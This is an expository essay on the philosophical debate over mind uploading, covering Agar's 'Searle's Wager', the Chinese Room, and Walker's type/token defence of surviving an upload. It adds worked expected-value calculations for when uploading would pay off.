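# Mark Walker's reply to Nicholas Agar's "Searle's Wager" against mind uploading

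## Agar's wager against uploading, 2010–2011

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying the whole of a person's psychology into a computer. The resulting computer-based being is usually called an upload. In the main case, a scanner records the brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings, destroying it in the process. Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive as the upload or die. In 2010 and 2011 Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, argued that a sensible person would refuse the procedure even if they believed it would probably work. Mark Walker, a philosopher at New Mexico State University, defended uploading in the same journal issue as Agar's 2011 article.

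In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) presents the choice to upload as a purchase. A customer enters a kiosk run by a corporation called U-Upload and steps into a scanner, which records the molecules of the brain and destroys it. A robot body, bought in advance, then begins to move, says that it has made it, and tells the sort of joke the family expects. On one reading, the customer has moved to a new body; on the other, the customer is dead and the robot is a convincing imitation. If the customer was healthy and could have walked away, the second reading means that they gave up a life they could have kept.

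Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, treats the decision to upload as a matter of prudential rationality, meaning what it makes sense to choose for your own good, given what you believe. He thinks a risk of failure that nobody can remove is enough to make uploading a bad choice, and he does not try to settle whether it works. He had already made the case in *Humanity's End* (Agar, 2010), which has a chapter on whether uploading is a good bet. According to Bronstein (2010), in a *Book review* for the same journal, the book as a whole places the burden of proof on enthusiasts for radical enhancement, who must show that they can avoid the dark outcomes.

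The argument also covers people who would never enter a kiosk but might replace their neurons with chips a few at a time. Agar counts this as uploading once the electronics, rather than the brain, become the main vehicle of the person's psychology. Gradual replacement still reaches that point, though the point may not be sharply defined.

### Kurzweil's promise and Searle's room

Agar argues against Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who expects people to replace their neurons with electronics because the electronics will be better. Kurzweil's general reason is that technology improves exponentially, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, while brains improve only at the pace of evolution. Computer signals are also already much faster, travelling at about 300 million metres per second compared with about 100 in brains, so he expects an electronic counterpart of a brain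 to think thousands to millions of times faster than the original. He forecasts that in the long run such minds will convert more and more of the universe into thinking machinery.

Uploading can appeal even to someone who doubts the forecast. In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) also thinks that humans who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Agar does not dispute this, and he accepts that a living brain can probably take only much smaller improvements.

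Kurzweil's promise depends on strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer could really think and be conscious. Weak AI, as Agar uses the term, is the view that computers can only simulate thought, much as a program can simulate a volcano without erupting. Whichever view is right about computers also applies to the computer that runs your copy. Agar writes that if strong AI is correct, uploading may be like surgery under general anaesthetic, where experience stops and then resumes, but that uploading ends experience as surely as a gunshot to the head if strong AI is mistaken.

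The case against strong AI comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching some shapes with others and handing certain shapes back. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the shapes he returns answers. The rules are so good, and he becomes so practised at following them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well. But he knows what the English sentences mean, while in Chinese he is only sorting shapes. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that the computer understands nothing either.

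A common reply is that Searle is merely one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Cole (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, notes that Kurzweil is among those who give this reply. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese for "hamburger". Some critics respond that a second mind that understands Chinese might then share his head without his knowing it.

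A different reply is more relevant to uploading. Suppose the program simulates each neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker, instead of following rules for conversation. Searle responds by replacing the neurons with water pipes. The man in the room now looks up which valves to open and shut, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and the system produces answers in Chinese. Searle sees no understanding in either the man or the pipes. He says the simulation reproduces the pattern of the firings but leaves out the causal powers by which a brain produces thought.

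If Searle is right about the pipes, a perfect scan of your brain would not help you. But this argument is weaker than the original, in which Searle did the work himself and could report that he understood nothing. With the pipes, as Cole points out, he relies on the intuition that waterworks do not think. Kurzweil objects that a brain works by shifting concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are meaningless in themselves, so the same reasoning would show that people do not understand anything.

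Searle's paper differs from Agar's use of it in two further ways. First, Searle does not deny that an artificial thing could think. He holds that brains are machines, and that a device made of other materials might think too if it had the right causal powers. He denies only that running a program is ever sufficient by itself. Second, the 1980 paper is about understanding. Searle later restated its conclusion as one about consciousness, but Cole notes that the original argument does not directly support the restatement. Someone could suppose, for example, that a robot is roughly as conscious as a dog but understands no language. A person at the kiosk cares most about consciousness, and could accept the whole Chinese Room argument and still be unsure what it implies about uploads.

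Agar's wager requires only that people be unsure whether Searle is right, provided that nobody can settle the question beforehand. He doubts that an experiment could settle it. If surgeons replaced the part of your brain that does arithmetic with an implant and asked whether multiplying 5 by 5 felt any different, you might well say no whether or not Searle is right. You mainly notice the answer, and an unconscious calculator could supply that along with reports on the intermediate steps. If Searle is right, a long series of such operations would resemble Alzheimer's disease, except that the patient would never fail at a task and so would never discover the loss.

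Asking people who had already uploaded would not help either. Uploads would insist that they were conscious, and Kurzweil expects them to be persuasive and to get angry with doubters, but Searle's theory predicts the same behaviour. Kurzweil granted the underlying difficulty in an exchange of letters with Searle in *The New York Review of Books*, where he wrote that objective measurement cannot penetrate subjective experience.

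### The four outcomes

Agar turns the remaining doubt into a bet, modeled on the one Blaise Pascal offered in the seventeenth century to people unsure whether God exists. Belief requires some time for religious observance, but if God exists, it brings an eternity in paradise. An infinite prize outweighs any finite sacrifice, however small the chance of winning it, so Pascal concluded that doubters should try to make themselves believe. Agar does not endorse Pascal's argument, but he borrows the idea that a proposition you think probably false can still determine what you ought to do. He calls his own version Searle's Wager, and it has four possible outcomes.

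| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you, and is conscious | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep your brain** | A: you live, with the enhancements a brain can accommodate, and miss the greater ones | B: you live, with the same enhancements, and have escaped death |
| **Upload and destroy your brain** | C: you live longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | D: you are dead, and a machine without consciousness has replaced you |

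Agar regards these alternatives as exhaustive, unlike Pascal's. Pascal left out possibilities such as a god who punishes belief, whereas a person either survives uploading or does not. The first column, though, combines two claims, that the upload is conscious and that it is you. The table also assumes that the original brain is destroyed; Agar has separate objections to making a copy while keeping the original.

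Nothing in the table is infinite, so Agar cannot ignore probabilities as Pascal could. A minute chance that Searle is right might not be worth worrying about. Agar's example is someone who gives strong AI an 80 percent chance of being true. That person could defend it vigorously in a seminar and still give the opposite view perhaps a 20 percent chance. Agar contends that 20 percent, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational. He thinks most believers in strong AI should be modest enough about philosophical argument to keep at least some such doubt. Neil Levy objects in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against actions that might entail death covers too many actions to guide anyone.

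Whether a 20 percent doubt is enough depends on how good and how bad the outcomes are. John Danaher (2011), in *Should we Upload Our Minds?*, a pair of blog posts on the book, restates the wager as a comparison of expected values, in which one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the higher total. He notes that there are no agreed figures for this calculation. Agar instead argues that D is much worse than B and that C is not much better than A.

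### What the candidate stands to lose

People with little time left lose less by dying, and Agar allows that a terminally ill patient might reasonably risk uploading. But he expects the typical candidate to be in a very different position. He draws on Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who hopes to defeat ageing by repairing the body and brain as they wear out. De Grey's near-term goal is longevity escape velocity, the point at which new therapies add more than a year to life expectancy each year. Steady progress would be enough to reach it, even without a final cure for cancer or heart disease, because each advance would keep people alive for the next one. De Grey thinks that anyone with access to the therapies at that stage could expect to live for about a thousand years.

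Agar claims that escape velocity will probably come before uploading, though he does not vouch for de Grey's timetable. Uploading requires a completed neuroscience and a perfect knowledge of how to turn every relevant function of the brain into computation. Escape velocity requires much less. If it does come first, the customer at the kiosk will have centuries of healthy, moderately enhanced life ahead, and would lose all of that in outcome D.

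This ranking of difficulty is plausible, but it is a guess about two technologies that do not exist, and the wager depends heavily on it. Michael Hauskeller made this point in a review of the book, quoted in a forum post on Agar's article, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. Hauskeller wrote that the purpose of uploading is to escape death, which is unavoidable for anyone who stays in an organic body. Refusing to upload is therefore a safe bet only if medicine has already dealt with ageing, and he found it odd for a critic of Kurzweil to be so optimistic about technology.

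### What the candidate stands to gain

Kurzweil's supporters can answer that an enormous prize justifies a risk. Agar replies that the prize is enormous only by an objective measure, and the chooser will not value it in proportion to its size. He compares a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of $1 million to one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 million. Each has an expected return of $100,000, yet most people would much prefer the first, because a million dollars buys many of the things they want and the other 99 million buy things they want less. If a person values the larger prize at only ten times the smaller, the second ticket is worth a tenth as much to them as the first.

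Agar suggests that enhancement works the same way. People who keep their brains will live much longer, stay free of disease, learn languages easily and play better bridge. These gains satisfy desires people already have. Few people have desires that only a mind a million times faster could satisfy, because desires move people to act, and people can currently do little to become such a mind. A superintelligent being might look down on these modest gains, as a billionaire looks down on a mere million, but nobody can decide from that standpoint before becoming superintelligent.

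Danaher has two worries about this. First, Agar seems to assume an aversion to risk, which is not part of the ordinary rule of maximising expected value, although this change would help his case. Second, it is unclear whether the lottery shows how people will choose or how they should. Agar can answer the first worry, since the falling value of extra money is enough to explain the preference, but the second is harder. A six-year-old has few desires that only an adult life could satisfy, yet it would be strange to infer that growing up is worth little to the child. If the same holds for uploads, present desires are a poor guide to what would be good for the person who has them.

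The lottery is also an imperfect match for the choice at the kiosk. Its larger prize is a hundred times less likely than the smaller one, whereas Agar's 80 percent believer is choosing between a sure thing and a four in five chance of something far bigger. People who would turn down the long shot in the lottery might take those odds. But the kiosk also carries a greater risk, because a person who loses there dies rather than just winning nothing.

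Agar has another argument, which does not depend on how large the benefits of uploading are. Judged by what people now care about most, radical enhancement may be worse than moderate enhancement. It may take away people's wish to protect their children or serve their moral and political ideals, even if it leaves them able to. He suspects that most parents would find the prospect of ceasing to care about their children as chilling as being unable to protect them. This argument relates to the main theme of *Humanity's End*, that some things are valuable to human beings in particular. How far it counts against uploading depends on how much the upload changes. A copy that ran at roughly human capacity would presumably still love its children, but it would also forgo most of the benefits Kurzweil offers.

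### The break-even point

Agar attaches no numbers to his four outcomes. The following calculation is an addition to his argument and not part of it. Count death, outcome D, as 0. Count an enhanced biological life as 1, whether it comes as outcome A or outcome B. Let C stand for the worth of a successful upload's life to the person choosing, on the same scale, and let p be that person's credence that he or she would survive. Then:

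- Keeping the brain is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1.
- Uploading is worth p × C + (1 − p) × 0 = p × C.

Uploading has the higher expected value if p × C > 1, that is, if C > 1/p. For a person with a credence of 0.5, the upload's life must be more than twice as good as the biological one. At Agar's figure of 0.8 it must be more than 1.25 times as good, and at 0.95 more than about 1.05 times. So his claim that a 20 percent doubt suffices is correct only if life as a successful upload is at most a quarter better than a long, healthy, enhanced life in a human body. He says that a doubt of less than 20 percent would also suffice, but for that to be true the upload's advantage would have to be even smaller.

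Danaher checked that Agar's two comparisons yield the conclusion for a certain range of values, and invited readers to prove it in general. The arithmetic also shows that no general proof is possible. Suppose that C is 1.1, which is surely "not much better", and that p is 0.95. Uploading is then worth 1.045 and refusing is worth 1, even though the candidate would lose everything if uploading failed. For any C above 1, some level of confidence short of certainty makes uploading the better bet.

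The longevity premise affects C because C is measured against the life the candidate would give up. If the candidate had only thirty more years instead of reaching escape velocity, C could easily be 10 or more, and a credence of just over 0.1 would justify the scan. The argument about children would lower C. If radical enhancement really would destroy what people most care about, C falls below 1, and uploading is a mistake even for someone certain of surviving it, so the case against uploading would not need Searle's argument.

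A candidate may also be unable to fix p and C separately. Agar suggests that consciousness may have a speed limit. Unconscious brain processes, such as working out the flight of a tennis ball or keeping the body upright, are very fast compared with conscious thought, and a mind running a million times faster might have no thoughts that last long enough to be conscious. A worried candidate could ask for slower circuits, but speed is much of the benefit Kurzweil promises, so the safer machine would also have a lower C.

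## Walker's 2011 case that a person can survive uploading

Walker separates the two claims that Agar's table runs together, about consciousness and survival, and adds a third, about the scan. He argues that anyone who believes in uploading must accept all of these theses:

1. Computers can support the properties that matter for being a person, such as thought and consciousness.
2. A scan can capture the information needed to reproduce those properties in a particular individual.
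3. The individual survives the process.

Walker acknowledges, citing Agar, that Searle's Chinese Room argument threatens the first thesis, but he sets the argument aside as beyond the scope of his paper. The second thesis also faces objections. Slicing a brain to record it layer by layer may damage the layers underneath, and flash-freezing it may destroy information. If people have souls that do some of their thinking, a brain scan would miss part of the person. A believer in souls could still accept the first thesis, since God might give souls to computers directly. Walker assumes both theses "without argument" and defends only the third.

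Walker therefore starts from a robot that is conscious and has all of the customer's memories, and asks whether it is the customer. Eric Olson's *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* (2017) explains why this remains an open question. There could be people in computers even if no human being could become one of them, just as there could be gods even if none of us could become a god.

Most of Walker's examples involve human bodies, not computers. He connects the two with what he calls the equivalency thesis: if a person can survive a move from one carbon body to another, a person can survive a move from a carbon body to a silicon one. He illustrates the first kind of move with an episode of *Star Trek* in which Captain Kirk and a former lover swap bodies. In Walker's version, tiny robots rearrange the chemicals already in each brain until it holds the other person's memories and personality,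 and no soul or brain tissue changes places.

Walker uses the thesis because it lets him draw on a large philosophical literature about body swaps, and because it guards against "substratism", his word for the prejudice that carbon-based beings are inherently superior to silicon-based ones. The second reason does little to show that the thesis is true. You could value silicon people as much as human ones and still doubt that you could become a silicon person, and Walker allows that a person's substrate might be part of their identity. In the forum post *"Personal Identity and Uploading", by Mark Walker*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suspected that the thesis either assumed the point at issue or added nothing to the argument, and decided that it added hardly anything. But Walker needs the thesis, because without it his examples would show at most that people can survive as flesh-and-blood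 replicas.

### The Teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller who presses a green button on Earth. A scanner records the state of every cell in his body while destroying his brain and body, then sends the record to Mars by radio. A machine there builds an exact copy of his body out of new matter. The person who wakes up in it remembers pressing the button and still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

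According to the psychological account, you survive if your memories, beliefs, desires and personality continue. The traveller's have continued, so he has reached Mars. Walker traces this account to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. The opposing view, which he calls somaticism, is that you survive only if your body continues. A somaticist concludes that the traveller died on Earth and that the man on Mars is a few minutes old. Somaticists can disagree about whether a continuing body is enough. If a falling piano leaves you in a permanent vegetative state, some will say that you still exist, and others that only your body does.

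Both sides agree that the man on Mars is exactly like the traveller. Parfit calls this qualitative identity and distinguishes it from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike without being one ball. Painting one red changes its appearance, but it is still numerically the same ball. The two sides disagree about whether the traveller and the man on Mars are numerically the same person.

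In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Clas Weber describes a middle position, a "narrow" mental view that he thinks is probably the standard one. It requires your mental life to continue and the same brain to sustain it throughout. Someone with this view could expect to survive the loss of every part of the body except the brain, but would refuse to use the Teletransporter. Walker does not discuss this view separately, but his examples bear on it because in each of them the old brain is lost along with the rest of the old body.

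Most of the students and friends Walker asked would not use the machine, and many of them compared it to suicide. Parfit found similar reactions and admitted that he still had some doubt himself. Walker considers this reluctance a serious challenge to uploading, since it suggests that most people are somaticists without knowing it. He has three arguments against somaticism.

### Three arguments against somaticism

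In Walker's first argument, advanced aliens called the Vorlons, from the television series *Babylon 5*, offer you an unknown Shakespeare play, either in his own handwriting or in an assistant's copy. You would naturally take the original, but if it lacks its last two pages and the copy is complete, the copy looks like the better choice. The Vorlons then tell you that within twelve hours you will have a stroke that destroys many of your memories, impairs your intelligence and ends your academic career. They cannot prevent the stroke, but they can make a molecule-for-molecule replica of you with healthy arteries. Only one of the two bodies may go on living. Most of the people Walker asked would keep the replica.

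A somaticist could explain this choice as a kind of self-sacrifice. You might want to spare your family the burden of caring for you, or want someone to finish your novel. Walker rules out these explanations by stipulating that your motives are purely selfish and that you would rather live with the stroke than die. He also stipulates that you want to finish the novel yourself, and would rather leave it unfinished than have anyone else complete it. If you still choose the replica, he argues, you must believe you will survive as the replica.

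This argument shows that few people value their bodies above everything else, but it does not establish that the replica is you. A commenter on Gwern's post accepted the Vorlons' offer but denied the conclusion, arguing that some things are more important than numerical identity. Parfit holds that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, and his reason (Parfit 1987) is that it is rational to care about the psychological connections that normally unify a life. A selfish person could therefore give the commenter's reply, wanting those connections to continue without believing that the replica was numerically the same person. The stipulations also make the original poll less useful, since people who chose the replica for their families' sake might now change their minds. Walker expects the example to convince only some somaticists. He mentions a character in a dialogue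 by the philosopher John Perry who accepts death rather than concede the point.

Walker's second argument is a thought experiment in which scientists discover that Vorlon machines vaporise people's bodies every night as they sleep and replace them with exact replicas. The replacements keep everyone alive, because an ancient war left radiation that kills intelligent beings within three days. A somaticist who learned this would have to conclude that nobody is more than a day old. Walker thinks most people would instead conclude that they had existed for years, and would not disown their children or hand back their degrees. If so, people may avoid the Teletransporter because they fear the unknown, and their reluctance is weaker evidence for somaticism.

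Walker claims only to have removed one support for somaticism, and even that is open to dispute. The same commenter compared the story to a discovery about gold. If we learned that the yellow metal in our jewellery had never had a stable atomic number, we would decide that atomic number was not what made it gold. But that would not make atomic number irrelevant in the actual world, where it is stable. Similarly, people in the Vorlon story might be right to say that they had survived the night, because in their world "the same person" has always applied to a series of replicas, while our use of the phrase developed around continuous bodies. People might also carry on as usual for practical reasons, since the children would still need care no matter who had fathered them.

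Somaticists can also explain why nightly vaporisation differs from the ordinary renewal of cells. Weber argues that a lasting object must largely cause its own later states. When parts change slowly, each new part has time to become an established part of the object before the next arrives. In his toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as established after three units of time. After ten units, replacing one part per unit leaves 97 established parts to cause the next state, while replacing ten per unit leaves 70. Replacing everything at once leaves none. Weber concludes that it is reasonable to expect to survive a gradual replacement of neurons but not a scan.

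Walker's third argument is about the law. He suggests that if the metaphysical arguments for and against somaticism were evenly balanced, society could choose between somaticism and the psychological account by their consequences. In his example, McCoy and Hatfield have invented a replicating machine and want to kill each other. McCoy believes that he would survive replication, and Hatfield believes that he would not. If the law is somaticist, McCoy can murder Hatfield, step into the machine and emerge as a legally new person who has committed no crime. If the law follows the psychological account, McCoy remains liable, and Hatfield would never use the machine to escape because he thinks it would kill him. Society could ban the machine, but anyone who needed replication to stay alive would then die.

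This is the weakest of the three arguments. The commenter on Gwern's post pointed out that a murderer could exploit the psychological rule too. Hatfield could kill McCoy and then have his own memory and personality altered so drastically that the law no longer counted him as the killer. A legislature could also close McCoy's loophole by making replicas answerable for their originals' crimes, without deciding whether they are the same people. And Walker does not defend the assumption that a rule's usefulness is evidence about what persons are.

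### Branching, types and tokens

Walker thinks the possibility of making more than one copy is the best support for somaticism. Parfit's traveller, after several trips to Mars, presses the button and finds himself still on Earth. A new scanner has recorded his body without destroying it, and he can talk to his replica by video link. The scanner has also damaged his heart, so he will die within days while the replica lives on. It is hard to believe that the replica is him. A company like U-Upload could also load one scan into a thousand robots, each of which would sincerely claim to be the customer.

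Walker states the resulting argument in three steps:

- **Premise 1.** Several replicas of one original are numerically different from each other.
- **Premise 2.** Preserving personal identity requires preserving numerical identity.
- **Conclusion.** Not all of the replicas preserve the original's identity.

If the original were the same person as both replica X and replica Y, then X and Y would be one person, but they are two. Olson concludes that a person would not survive a single upload either, because the procedure is the same whether the company makes one copy or two. Walker notes that the problem with multiple copies would arise even before they had different experiences, as when a thousand replicas wake at the same moment in identical rooms.

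Walker answers that "identity" is ambiguous. The philosopher Charles Peirce observed that a page may contain about twenty occurrences of "the", although English has only one such word. The occurrences are tokens and the word is a type. Two printed copies of *Hamlet* are also different tokens of one type. When the argument is applied to *Hamlet*, its second premise is false if "numerical identity" means token identity, because the play survives although Shakespeare's manuscript is lost. The first premise is false if the term means type identity, because your copy and mine contain the same play. Walker proposes that the distinction also applies to persons, so that somaticism is correct about person-tokens and the psychological account is correct about person-types.

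He supports this proposal by applying it to the earlier cases:

| Case | Does the original token survive? | Does the type survive? | What Walker takes this to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | No | Yes | People hesitate to give up a token just to save three weeks' travel |
| Healthy replica before a stroke | No | Yes | People accept the loss because the original is about to suffer serious damage |
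| Nightly replacement | No | Yes | People feel little threat because each token is only a day old |
| Scanner that spares the original | Yes, on Earth | Yes, on both planets | The person on Earth has the better claim to be the traveller |
| A thousand replicas and no original | No | Yes, in every replica | Nobody has to pick out the real one |

In the nightly case, Walker compares losing a day-old token to losing a copy of *Hamlet* he bought yesterday, which would upset him less than losing the copy he had as a student. This is a fair account of sentimental value, but if somaticism is right about tokens, a conscious being ends each night, and its short past does not obviously make its death less serious.

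Walker also offers his opponents a dilemma. Suppose the company destroys the original and makes three replicas. If the original is none of them, he says, the objection is really somaticism. If the original is exactly one of them, nothing about the replicas determines which, so the choice is arbitrary. Walker overlooks a view that many psychological theorists hold, according to which you survive as a replica provided there is only one. They can agree that the original is none of the three without being somaticists. Walker could answer them with Olson's objection that it is arbitrary for making a second copy, which has no effect on the first, to prevent you from surviving as the first. The rule also implies that if Martians secretly scanned you tonight and built a replica, you would cease to exist in your own bed without anyone noticing.

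### Whether a person can be a type

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021), Jonah Goldwater agrees with Walker about what uploading would require. He points out that a fax machine sends only information, which another machine uses to mark a different sheet of paper. A novelist whose manuscript burns still has the novel if there is an accurate copy, but a painter whose canvas burns has lost the painting, however good the photographs. Goldwater concludes that a mind can be uploaded only if it is like the novel, an abstract object that can exist in many places at once. He takes no position on whether minds are like that, but notes that the leading theories of personal identity, including Locke's, treat them as particular things. Walker has therefore altered the psychological account by applying it to types.

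*Hamlet* is also a convenient example for Walker, since a painting would have suggested the opposite conclusion. Another commenter on Gwern's post argued that texts have types only because readers share conventions about which marks matter. If nobody could read an alien message, we could copy it only by reproducing the whole object. No convention settles which features of a brain a copy must share to count as the same person. People also change, unlike a finished play. Walker's thousand replicas are exactly alike when they wake, but he does not say how far they can diverge and remain tokens of one type.

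Olson's more basic objection is that a pattern of the kind two computers could share cannot do anything, or even change. When you move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but the square pattern does not become circular. Olson does change, since he is sometimes awake and sometimes asleep, so he cannot be a pattern. He could be a particular thing that has a pattern, but that would not explain how the thing gets into a computer. He thinks people are material things, probably animals. An animal can replace all its matter over time but not all at once, and a scan leaves it on the table, alive or dead.

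Goldwater suggests in reply that abstract objects can perhaps change, since an author can revise a novel itself and not only one copy. He also suggests that if an abstract person cannot strictly think, the body or computer that embodies it can think on its behalf, much as someone who believed they were an immaterial soul could still say "I can run fast". He finds in Parfit the worry that nobody could properly love a type, and answers that people love symphonies. But love for a person may be less easily shared among copies. According to *What Matters in Love* (2018), the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that our present conception of love would begin to crumble in a world with several replicas of the beloved.

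Goldwater's second reply makes a concession that matters to anyone considering the kiosk, because if embodied tokens do the thinking, they also have the experiences. Another company's performance of *Hamlet* tomorrow does not make tonight's performance last any longer. A customer who fears that their own experience will stop might therefore accept everything Walker says about types and still be afraid.

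Walker could answer the metaphysical part of this challenge by returning to the example of plays. Philosophers disagree about what types are and whether they exist, but everyone needs some account of how two people can read the same play. Walker says that whichever account works for plays can also be used for persons. This answers the charge that person-types are uniquely mysterious, but it does not show that a type can have experiences, because plays do not have them.

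His second answer is more promising because it depends less on types. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins objects that identity means being literally one thing, and that two exactly similar things are still two. According to a summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Hopkins also thinks that talk of "transferring" a mind is a misleading metaphor. Walker finds it perverse to say that he and Hopkins read exactly similar plays rather than the same one. But he adds that even if Hopkins is right, "exact similarity" may be all we want in certain cases, such as the stroke. On this reply, it is enough that the robot's existence gives the customer most of what they wanted from their own future, even if the customer does not become the robot.

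Olson tests that claim by imagining kidnappers who will scan your brain without harming it, create a computer person just like you, and then torture whichever of the two you choose. If psychological continuity is all that matters, you should be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the computer person, and suspects that if he were completely selfish he would not care about the computer person at all. Walker can explain the preference, since the human being preserves both token and type and the computer person only the type. He cannot so easily explain a complete lack of concern, because he thinks type identity also matters. Olson says he is not very confident in these reactions, and many people have the opposite reaction to Walker's stroke case. But in the kidnapping case you can protect a healthy original, while before the stroke you can only choose between a damaged original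 and a sound replica.

### Walker's case for paying the price

Walker concludes that uploading destroys the token but keeps the type, and that both matter. Parfit, by contrast, regards replication as about as good as ordinary survival. Walker thinks a person who uploads loses something real and needs a reason to accept the loss.

Walker suggests long life and enhancement as possible benefits of uploading. An upload could keep backup copies, so a piano falling on its robot body would only be an inconvenience. It could move from one computer to another for as long as the universe could support computers. It might see infrared light and X-rays, and add memory or processing power as needed. Walker cites speculation about computers the size of Jupiter, whose intelligence would exceed ours by more than ours exceeds a laboratory rat's. He does not argue that these would be real benefits, but says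 that if they are, it might be rational to give up the token for them, as it is in the stroke case.

Walker's distinction between types and tokens complicates both benefits. He identifies tokens by their physical embodiment, so restoring a backup in a new body would preserve the type but create another token. The immortality he describes belongs to the type, and many individual tokens could still end. Enhancement puts the type at risk too. If memories, desires and personality make someone the type of person they are, a mind the size of a planet may not be the same type as the original person. Walker acknowledges in a note that radical enhancement might threaten identity, and cites an earlier paper of his on the subject.

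## What Walker's case does to the wager, 2011–2014

The two philosophers say little about each other in print. Walker cites Agar once, when he sets Searle's objection aside, and Agar does not discuss types and tokens. But their articles ran back to back in the 2011 issue, and each thanks the other at the end, so they had probably discussed the subject.

Agar and Walker appeared side by side again three years later in *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick 2014), a collection about uploaded and machine minds. Russell Blackford also edited the journal that had published the 2011 articles. Agar's chapter is called "On the Prudential Irrationality of Mind Uploading" and Walker's "Uploading and Personal Identity". Walker's chapter has the same sections as his article, except that it omits the one on practical ethics, which contained the story of McCoy and Hatfield.

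The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the collection *Intelligence Unbound* separates the question of consciousness from the question of survival, as Walker does. The reviewer singles out Agar's chapter as an attempt to avoid both questions by weighing harms and benefits, and does not mention Walker's chapter. But Agar needs some view of what happens to the person who uploads to judge how good or bad each outcome is, and Walker's theory changes that judgment.

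### The doubt that Walker leaves in place

Walker's most persuasive case for giving up a body is the stroke case, in which the replica is made of flesh. Its brain would have whatever causal powers Searle thinks a mind needs, so Searle could accept that the replica was conscious and still refuse to enter the kiosk.

Walker uses the equivalency thesis to extend the lesson of the stroke case from humans to robots. The thesis rests on his assumption that computers can have all the properties that personal identity requires. Someone who gives that assumption a credence of 0.8 can apply the lesson to robots with a confidence of at most 0.8. Walker's argument does not reduce the doubt on which Agar's wager depends.

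In his introduction to Blackford and Broderick's collection, Damien Broderick ignores the difference between flesh and silicon. He asks a reader dying of an incurable disease to imagine being offered a young body grown from their own stem cells and imprinted with their memories, a robot equivalent, or an emulation inside a powerful computer. Searle's argument is an objection to the robot and the emulation, but not to the stem-cell body.

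### A third outcome

Agar's table leaves out the possibility that the robot is conscious but is somebody else. Michael Hauskeller, in the review quoted in the forum post on Agar's article, read the risk more broadly, as the danger that you die and leave behind something, conscious or not, that is not you. On that reading, a candidate for uploading could lose either because the robot is not conscious or because it is conscious but somebody else, and the probability of surviving must allow for both.

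Walker instead treats the conscious robot as a new token of the customer's type, so the customer has survived in one sense and died in another. If he is right, this is the best result a destructive scan can have, because the scan always ends the original token. The customer would never simply live on in the way Kurzweil promises.

Neither author says how much this partial survival is worth. The earlier break-even calculation can include it, although the arithmetic is again an addition to both papers and the figures are invented. Let t be the share of a successful upload's worth that is left, for the person choosing, when only the type survives. If t is 1, losing the token costs nothing. If t is 0, the copy's life is worth nothing to you, however well it goes. Let p now be your credence that the upload would be a conscious and accurate copy. Let S be the worth of the life you would have if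 you stayed in your body, with a long, healthy, enhanced life still counting as 1. Then:

- Staying is worth S.
- Uploading is worth p × t × C + (1 − p) × 0 = p × t × C.

Uploading has the higher expected value if C > S / (p × t). With p at 0.8, the life of a successful upload has to be worth at least this much:

| Person choosing | S | C needed if t = 1 | C needed if t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with a long enhanced life ahead | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
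| About to have a disabling stroke | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Dying | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Halving t doubles how good an upload's life must be for uploading to be worthwhile, which matters most to the healthy. They now need an upload's life to be 2.5 times as good as their current one, instead of 1.25 times. For the sick, the alternative to uploading is so poor that it more than makes up for the loss of the token. The stroke patient is better off uploading even if the upload's life would be somewhat worse than a healthy human life, and for the dying patient it need only be an eighth as good as a healthy one.

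For the healthy customer, then, Walker's theory strengthens the wager. Even if someone proved that computers can be conscious and that the scan is perfect, so that p rose to 1, a healthy person with t at 0.5 would still need C to be above 2. If Agar is right that life as an upload is not much better than an enhanced biological life, that person should not upload, even with Searle's doubts about machine consciousness settled. A candidate who rejects Walker's theory but sees a 50 percent chance that a conscious copy would be them needs the same C, because a 50 percent chance of surviving completely has the same expected value as a guarantee of surviving by half.

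Walker's best answer is that C is very large. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that even a small chance of anti-ageing treatment and uploading can make the far future the main influence on a person's expected well-being. If C could be in the thousands, a threshold of 2.5 would deter hardly anyone from uploading. But anti-ageing treatment would also make staying biological better, so their argument does not by itself favour uploading. Agar could also repeat his lottery argument.

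### How much the token is worth

Walker says type and token both matter but does not weigh them against each other. His informal polls narrow the range of t a little. In the stroke case, p is 1 because nobody doubts that a flesh replica would be conscious, and the replica's healthy life is worth 1 before any discount for the lost token. A selfish person who chooses it over a damaged life worth 0.3 must have a t above 0.3. Someone who refuses the Teletransporter must have a t far enough below 1 that saving three weeks on the trip to Mars does not make up the difference.

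Most of the people Walker asked about each case gave these answers. A person who gave both could have a t from 0.3 to nearly 1, which at Agar's figure of 0.8 puts the bar for a healthy customer between about 1.25 and about 4.2. Questions about progressively milder strokes would narrow this range. The upper limit is uncertain because Walker suspects that fear of the unknown explains some of the refusals. Those people may care less about their tokens than their answers suggest.

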